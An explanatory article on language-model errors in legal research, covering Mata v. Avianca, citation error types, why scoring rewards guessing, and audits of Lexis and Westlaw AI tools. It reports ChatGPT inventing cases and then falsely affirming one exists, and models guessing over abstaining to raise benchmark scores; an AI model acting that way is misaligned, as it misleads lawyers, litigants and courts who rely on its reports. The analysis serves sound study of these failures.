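# Language-model errors in legal and regulatory compliance work

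## Kinds of error and why legal texts are relied on

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Lawyers, compliance staff and people without a lawyer use chatbots built on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, to research and draft legal documents. Some of the output is false, such as a court case that never took place, a quotation that no judge wrote, or a deadline from the wrong rule. A model error is a false or garbled statement of law or fact in that output. The more familiar term is hallucination, which *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) defines as fluent text that is factually incorrect or unsupported. Other researchers define it more narrowly or more broadly, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

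Many of these errors concern authority, the legal term for a case, statute, regulation or piece of official guidance cited to support a statement of law.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example comes from the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the limit.

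Steven Schwartz, who did the work, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". The judge's sanctions opinion, Castel (2023), *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, reproduces his prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". The answer was general and named no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific federal holdings and further cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up". He did not ask in any of these prompts whether the argument was correct.

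Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers and filed them on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read them for style but had not looked at any of the cases they cited, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than twenty-five years.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca passed their reply on without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. He admitted at the hearing that he had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and not found it, though it is unclear when he searched. In April the judge ordered copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had made up six of them. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether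 *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". He admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT only on 25 May, after the judge had threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

On 22 June Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly and to write to Mata and to each judge named on a fake opinion. He found bad faith largely in what the lawyers did after others had raised doubts. If they had admitted the truth in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different". In a separate ruling that day he dismissed the suit, holding that nothing can toll the Convention's time limit, so the proposition that the invented cases supported was also wrong.

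The fake opinions had case captions, docket numbers, judges' names and pages of legal analysis, but reading them exposed their flaws. The *Varghese* opinion begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes, without explanation, a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

### The parts of a citation

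A US case citation works like a postal address. Castel's own opinion has one, and in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025) it begins with the case name, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, and goes on:

678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448–49 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

- *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* is the case name, made up of the parties.
- 678 is the volume.
- F. Supp. 3d is the reporter, meaning the series of law reports: here the third series of the Federal Supplement, which publishes opinions of federal trial courts.
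- 443 is the page on which the opinion begins.
- 448–49 is the pincite, the exact pages that hold the cited passage.
- S.D.N.Y. is the court, the Southern District of New York, and 2023 is the year of decision.

Any part of a case citation can be wrong while the rest is right. A wrong volume or page leads to another case or to nothing. A wrong court can make a ruling look binding where it is not. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers cite those by their number in a commercial database, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw.

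Correct formatting is not evidence that a citation is real. The fake *Varghese* citation, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), has the usual form, and volume 925 of the Federal Reporter does have a page 1339. But that page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court.

### Why readers trust a citation without opening it

In a common-law system such as that of the United States, a court's ruling on a point of law becomes a precedent that lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow and other courts may find persuasive. Because cases are part of the law, citing an invented one misrepresents the law.

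A citation also implies that somebody has read the source. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York wrote that lawyers must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on, as the law blog Internet Cases reported. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that its legal contentions rest on a reasonable inquiry, and readers assume that the inquiry was made.

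Checking everything again would take a lot of time. The longest brief collected for *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. Judges, clerks and attorneys also often put a short bracketed summary after a citation, starting with words like "holding that" or "finding that". Demir and Canbaz describe these summaries as a compact way to convey what matters in the cited case, and a reader who has one may see little need to open the opinion. Clients have usually paid a lawyer to do this reading for them. A compliance officer, whose job is to keep an organisation within the rules, may have no legal training and no subscription to a case database.

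Even opposing lawyers, who have good reason to check a filing's citations, may not do so. In *United States v. Cohen*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2024) described a motion that cited three nonexistent appeals-court rulings. Government lawyers filed their opposition without pointing this out. The problem came to light when a new lawyer for Cohen reported that she had been "unable to verify" the citations.

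### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in court filings into five kinds. The most obvious is the non-existent citation. A plaintiff in Nevada without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In a case name mismatch, the name belongs to one case and the reference to another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a Pennsylvania state decision, but the Westlaw number in the citation leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York. Both kinds count as fabricated citations, and anyone who can look up the reference will notice them.

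A wrong pincite gives the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues found one in a brief written before language models were in use. The brief cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision instead of page 68. They also inserted such errors into their test material, for instance by changing page 514 of a decision to page 511.

Misquotation attributes to a judge words the judge did not write. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, an immigration lawyer quoted the Supreme Court's *Landon v. Plasencia* as saying that the Court had never held an alien to be entitled to "no due process whatsoever". *Landon* is a real case, and the lawyer cited it by volume, page and year, but it does not contain the quoted sentence.

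A misgrounded citation misrepresents the content of a real decision, which does not support the statement it is cited for. The statement may be a paraphrase rather than a quotation. Liu and colleagues give an example from a defamation suit, in which a lawyer wrote that the Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had required plaintiffs to show the precise defamatory content and its origin. The opinion does not address this point.

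A single brief can contain several kinds of error. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found serious fault with all nine case citations in a brief. Four misstated the law of a real case, four attributed invented quotations to real cases, and one was to a case that did not exist. Checking only whether the cases existed would have caught one of the nine. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer used an AI tool to draft a brief that also contained more than one kind of error, with both fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

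How hard each kind of error is to detect depends on which sources the checker has to open. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and tested whether several models could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to a free case database, found every non-existent citation and every name mismatch. It also found 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresentations, but it found only 52.8% of wrong pincites, mainly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

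These figures need careful reading because the planted errors differ from real ones. The planted non-existent citations used reporters that do not exist, which makes them easier to catch than *Varghese*. The planted misquotations swapped a word or two for synonyms, whereas the one in *Kaur* was a whole invented sentence. How hard an error is to catch also does not show how much harm it does. A wrong pincite takes the reader some minutes of searching, while misrepresented content can decide a case. Demir and Canbaz found that models caught misrepresentations more easily when the opinion contradicted the claim than when it did not address it. *Blackwell* is an example of the second kind, and no single sentence in the opinion would have alerted a reader skimming it.

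### Errors in stating a rule

Besides errors involving cases, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* lists fake academic articles and false quotations from a Restatement, a scholarly summary of US law that judges often consult. Compliance work usually relies on statutes and regulations, and the errors there take somewhat different forms.

A language model's answer may state a rule correctly but give the wrong article or section number. It may use wording from a superseded version of the law, or from a draft that was never enacted in that form. It may present a rule that is not yet in effect as current law, or give the date a law was adopted as the date people must start obeying it. It may also omit an exception.

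A single reference to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can contain several of these errors. Article 31 of the European Commission's 2012 proposal required a company that suffered a breach of personal data to notify the regulator within 24 hours where feasible. Legislators changed the period to 72 hours, and the duty is in Article 33 of the text they adopted in 2016. The regulation did not apply until 25 May 2018. Someone who copied "24 hours, Article 31" from the proposal into a breach procedure would have used a genuine official document but got both the period and the article wrong.

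Looking up the reference helps less here than with cases. A search for *Varghese* finds no such case, but Article 31 also exists in the adopted regulation, where it deals with something else. When the model has used a superseded version, even the article number is right, and the reader has to know which text was in force on which day.

### When a real citation does not license the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should judge legal hallucination as a failure of "legal warrant", and stop treating it as mainly a matter of fake cases or inaccurate facts. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A claim has warrant only if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the legal status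 that the writer gives it. For example, a claim that presents a dissent as the court's ruling fails the last condition, even if it quotes the dissent accurately.

Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The model's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, is current and binding, and sets a 30-day period for ordinary civil appeals. But because the opponent is a federal agency, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) applies instead and allows 60 days. The error is in applying the rule to this case, so the citation does not support the advice. If the opponent were a private company, the same answer and citation would be correct.

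A person who believed the answer in this example and noticed on day 40 that the supposed deadline had passed would abandon an appeal that was still open.

This error differs somewhat from misrepresented content because the model may describe the source accurately. "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period" is a fair account of the rule, and a checker who compared the two would pass it. The error appears only when someone compares the rule with the facts of the case. This matters a good deal in compliance work, where most questions are about whether a rule currently applies to the organization.

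The evidence for the wider argument is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions with three answers each, and wrote all eighteen answers by hand. This is enough to show that a reviewer can separate "the source exists" from "the source licenses the claim", but not, as they acknowledge, how often real systems fail in this way. They answer the objection that law is too contested for such labels by saying that reviewers should mark unsettled questions as unsettled. The time required is another concern. They estimate 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass and another 20 to 40 for legal review of difficult items. They concede that the case for warrant labels would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdict on real answers.

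### Ordinary human slips

People made citation errors long before language models existed. While testing their checkers on briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten human errors, including "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659, "624 F.3d" for 642 F.3d, and *Plyer v. Doe* for *Plyler v. Doe*. They also point to a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009. Some older misstatements were worse than typing errors. Castel recalls a lawyer who used ellipses so freely that they changed a court's holding, and another who relied on a single decision without disclosing that an appeals court had vacated it.

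Unlike a fabricated citation such as *Varghese*, the mistyped "624 F.3d" refers to a real case, which the author had probably read and which a reader can find by swapping two digits. Liu and colleagues describe fabricated citations as rare before language models, and they have since counted more than a thousand filings that contain them.

Misquoted and misrepresented authorities are much harder to attribute, because a careless lawyer and a language model can make the same errors. One of the lawyers behind the nine-citation brief told the court that he had taken his authorities from an AI research tool and had not double-checked them. He thought that either he had mistakenly put quotation marks around summaries or the tool had wrongly marked them as quotations.

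## Why language models misstate the law

### Writing a citation with no case behind it

A language model writes a citation the same way it writes everything else. It gives every possible next piece (a word, part of a word, or a number) a probability based on the text so far, picks one of the more likely pieces, and repeats. After the name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* in a legal argument, the likely next piece is a volume number, followed by a reporter such as F.3d, a page number, and a court and year in parentheses. ChatGPT could produce "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" although no such decision exists, because each piece only had to be plausible after the ones before it.

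Language models learn the form of a legal citation in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they practise predicting the next word. The form is easy to learn because citations all look alike. Learning which volume and page belong to which case is much harder, because no pattern predicts them. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to training software on photographs of pets. The software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out an animal's birthday from its picture, however much it practises.

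Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a proof. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, where the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take the test: count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

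error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and a series of law reports with hundreds of volumes has hundreds of thousands of wrong citations for each case. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that cannot tell true from false will get half of the test wrong, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100%.

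The proof assumes training text with no errors, so cleaning up the text would not solve the problem. It also gives a rule of thumb that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since it appears many times in the training text.

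Citations fit the rule of thumb less well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People mention published work repeatedly, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores references less well than a database does, which is plausible but not part of their proof.

Models remember a good deal of case law, but their memory has gaps. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave ten models only a case's citation and asked which of five holdings belonged to it. (A holding is a court's ruling on the legal question before it.) Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time and OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini 34.7%. When a model cites a case it doesn't remember, the citation looks the same as any other.

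### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this effort.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The first model answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four more right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. The second model ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. If the leaderboard also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would score 28.

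Real models show the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

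o4-mini was more accurate, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With the penalty, both models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

Of ten influential benchmarks examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave little. One simple safeguard is to have a model generate two answers and decline to respond if they conflict. In a test on four leading models, this reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

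*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer must lose nine points, so that nine right answers offset one wrong one. When the researchers stated the scoring in the prompt, the two-answer safeguard raised scores at every penalty they tried.

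Guessing raises a model's score under common scoring methods, but how much of any particular model's guessing comes from this is less clear. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions even though its makers faced the same leaderboards as everyone else, so the incentive does not make guessing inevitable. But instructions can easily change this behavior. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Schwartz's repeated requests for more cases may have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, though nobody has tested that.

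### Where retrieval can fail

Legal research companies have mostly tried to fix the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. They put more than 200 legal questions to three such products in spring 2024 and found fewer errors than GPT-4 made without documents, but still many. Because the products list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could often work out where an answer had gone wrong.

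The search can fetch the wrong document because most retrieval software looks for text that resembles the question, and in law similar text can be irrelevant. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Another question described a suit over a fatal plane crash and asked whether the court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. A law student would have recognized before searching that the question was about negligence, but Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

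Sometimes the search misses the document that answers the question. *Legal-DC* (2026), a test of retrieval on legal documents, describes a search that found plenty of text about purchases but missed the provision linking ownership to a duty to register under one's real name. The model may then write a fluent answer from what the search did find. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls it "abstention failure" when a model answers even though the documents do not contain the answer.

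Even a relevant document may be out of date. When a later decision overrules an earlier one, the earlier one is no longer law on that point, but its text stays in the database unchanged. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

A citator, the service that shows whether a case is still good law, does not always catch an answer that relies on overruled law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it relied on the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. But it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that describes *Casey* and had not itself been overturned, so the citation carried a favourable signal. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any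 citation, which left the reader no case to check. The researchers suspect that the software was filtering out cases with a warning flag after the model had used them.

The model can also misread a document that is relevant and current. Only part of a judicial opinion is the holding. The opinion also sets out the parties' arguments and often a lower court's ruling, and it may come with a dissent, in which a judge explains their disagreement with the majority. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by Linden, the defendant. The tool also attributed a lower court's ruling to the Alaska Supreme Court, which had reversed it. A model can make the same kind of mistake with a dissent because it discusses the same law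 as the majority opinion in the same confident tone.

A model sometimes relies on its training even when it has been given the right text. Magesh and colleagues point out that its training data may contain a general rule far more often than the exception that applies. The appeal deadline that Taranukhin and Shwartz use as their example has such an exception: it is 30 days in ordinary civil cases but 60 when a federal agency is a party.

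Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the bad answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's bad answers. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which passages reached the model, so these shares are informed guesses. The products have also changed since 2024. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) also describes a shift in errors, from inventing citations to relying on real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

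### Questions that start from a mistake

A language model may misstate the law because the user's question contains an error. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's surname, Luther. When another question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added more false information.

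Agreeing with a mistaken user was the exception, and it contributed to at most 6% of any product's bad answers. The main test included 22 questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the premise, and Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer.

People without lawyers may fare worse. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that researchers test models on questions a lawyer has already tidied up, whereas self-represented litigants bring popular misconceptions and leave out facts they do not know are important. They think a model is likely to accept such a misconception and build on it, but they do not measure how often this happens. They have better evidence on missing facts, citing a general, non-legal study in which models filled in an assumed fact without saying so 41.1% of the time. Somebody who asks about an appeal deadline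 without mentioning that the opponent is a federal agency could get the 30-day answer this way.

### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested directly whether models notice that the authority they need is absent. The test uses 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, taken from a larger collection called CaseHOLD. Each excerpt cites a case and originally stated that case's holding in brackets. CaseHOLD blanks out the holding and offers five candidates, the real one and four similar-sounding ones from other cases.

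Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 randomly chosen items, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that "none" became the right answer. In one of these items, a court had cited *In re Bernal* after saying it was not the court's place to introduce a remedy in hindsight. All six generative models chose a holding about remedies from a different case.

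He also tested four decision models, which are built on language models too but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first of them, TypeSafe's Jev, came out in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
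| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

In the original test, which always included the right holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked it 88.2% of the time. When the right holding was removed, the model still picked an answer in 38% of cases. A good score on finding authority is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when there is none to find. Jev was the most cautious, but it declined to answer about one in four questions that it could have answered.

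The scoring problem also appears here. Across all 5,314 items, pplx-decider was 73.1% accurate and Jev 63.9%, but when no authority fitted, pplx-decider chose a false one nearly twice as often as Jev. A lawyer can correct an unnecessary "none" with a few minutes of searching, while a wrong holding can end up in a brief.

Asking the model how sure it is helps less than one would hope. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% to its wrong picks. Requiring a second system to agree worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

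The generative models were mostly small, cheap ones, and Demir ran those that had a reasoning setting at the lowest level above none. Larger models allowed more reasoning might do better, but this is uncertain because Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. Demir also used only one prompt for each kind of model. He tested only one kind of absence, a swapped holding, and not cases that a later court had overruled or that came from the wrong jurisdiction. His models could also choose "none of these", an option that a lawyer typing a question into a chatbot seldom provides.

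### When the right sources are supplied

Researchers can also remove the search step by giving the model the correct documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) did this with 532 questions on Canadian case law. Gemini's answers were accurate 43% of the time when the software had to find the cases and 58% when the researchers supplied them. Better retrieval would therefore help a lot, but about four in ten answers were still wrong even with the right cases in the prompt. The remaining errors included misapplied legal tests and statements attributed to the wrong document. The percentages are approximate because a language model graded the answers, and its agreement with two other model graders ranged only from moderate to strong.

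Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, supplied statutes instead of cases. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams in three ways: alone, with sample answers from earlier exams, and with both the sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent cited in the 189 answers. A reference counted as false if the source did not exist as named or if the answer contradicted the source's text.

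For OpenAI's o3, false references fell from 34.7% with the question alone to 30.8% with sample answers added, and to 22.8% with the statute text added as well. The statute text therefore accounts for about eight percentage points of the drop. It helped Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus more, reducing false references from 17.6% to 5.1%, while GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

A model can have a low error rate because it cites little and still write poor answers. GPT-4o's rate was low from the start, at 11.7%, but it made only 103 references in its first 21 answers, while o3 made 681. The legal experts who graded the answers also gave the lowest marks to GPT-4o's.

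Supplying a language model with a source helps mainly with what is in that source. Choi and colleagues supplied statutes but no collection of precedents, and across all models and prompts, 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. A legally trained member of the team had also selected the right statutes by hand, using published answers. A research tool has to find the right statutes itself, and can fail in all the ways that Magesh and colleagues documented.

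More accurate references also did little for o3's legal analysis. Its average mark was 29.4 out of 100 with sample answers alone and 30.5 with the statutes added. The experts commented on some of the three models' answers. Their complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell by about half when the models had the statutes, from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

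## Choosing a research tool: what the audits measured

In May 2024, researchers from Stanford and Yale put 202 legal questions to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and judged 42% of the answers accurate. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that in its own testing the tool was about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024).

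Both figures could have been reported honestly. Before relying on either, a buyer needs to know who chose the questions, what the graders counted as an error, how they treated refusals, which version of the product they tested and when, and who paid for the work. Without the company's questions and grading rules, nobody outside it can explain the other 48 percentage points.

### Early figures for general chatbots

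Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic measurement of how often language models hallucinate about court cases. They drew random cases from the federal trial courts, the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court, and asked four general-purpose models about them. Some questions were simple, such as whether a case existed. Others asked what a court had held or how two cases related as precedents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the facts. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, hallucinating 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did worst, at 88%.

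These figures are out of date. The models had no documents to consult, and their developers have since replaced all four. The random sample probably also made the test harder than everyday work, because most federal cases are obscure and the models did better on recent and well-known ones. Current writers still quote the 58% figure, including Lou and Shin, who add that models have since improved "by leaps and bounds."

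### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

All four of those researchers then worked on the study by Magesh and colleagues, which tested products that law firms pay for. Its examples of failed retrieval are in the previous section. Buyers need to know how the researchers arrived at their percentages.

The researchers preregistered the study by filing their questions with a public registry before running them, so they could not later pick the questions that made the tools look bad. They had already tried one question, on abortion law, and they reworded a few others during testing, but leaving out the reworded ones barely changed the results. They took 40 questions from an existing legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

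| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, legal doctrines, what a case held |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

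The graders first asked whether each answer was correct. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, while a partial answer with nothing false in it counted as correct. They then asked whether each correct answer was grounded, meaning that the cited sources supported its main points. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. The same answer is still correct, but misgrounded, if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it has no citation.

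Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They called it accurate if it was correct and grounded, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no authority.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

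Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same error rate in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its errors down largely by not answering. If incomplete answers are left out, the error rate is about 45% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool, and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Longer answers also have more chances to contain a false statement, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If an answer makes ten separate statements and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers will contain an error. Westlaw's 33% rate is per answer, so the share of its statements that were false could be much lower, but a lawyer who wanted to catch the errors would still have had to check every statement.

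For comparison, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). This comparison may favor the legal products somewhat, because GPT-4 had no documents to work from. The researchers also told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would resemble those of the other tools. Such an instruction can make a model guess more, as happened with GPT-5-mini.

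Grading legal answers also takes judgment. A fourth reviewer, who had not seen the others' labels, agreed with the first label on 85.4% of the 48 answers they checked. Since they disagreed on about one label in seven, a gap of two or three points between products is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 17% and 33% is much too large to be explained by disagreement over labels.

Magesh and colleagues say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in daily use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. They deliberately chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and hard questions are fair for that purpose. The tools also got ordinary bar exam questions wrong, and they were most accurate on an unusual type, questions with false premises.

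### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not test Westlaw's research tool. The only Thomson Reuters product it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on guides, templates and checklists, and it compared the results with those of Lexis+ AI, which searches case law. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) described this as a comparison of unlike products. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching case law. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge officer, asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's example questions, about a dissent that Justice Ginsburg never wrote, and the tool corrected the mistake.

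The objection was sound, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers ran the same questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May. It answered more than twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI had, but also gave almost twice as many false or misgrounded answers.

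The two sides were also counting different errors. Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, had said on a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but in context he was talking about made-up cases and statutes. In most of the Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe, the tool cited a real case but got its holding wrong, sometimes stating the opposite. The 33% figure therefore doesn't refute Dahn's claim about invented cases, although the tool did invent a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. A buyer who took "nearly zero" to cover all errors would still have been badly misled.

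LexisNexis raised a similar point about definitions. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations". That promise depends on the word "linked", because a link shows that the document is in the company's database. Magesh and colleagues reply that on this definition a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and its citations would still count as hallucination-free. Their definition is more useful to someone relying on the answer, since a working link does not show that the case supports the claim.

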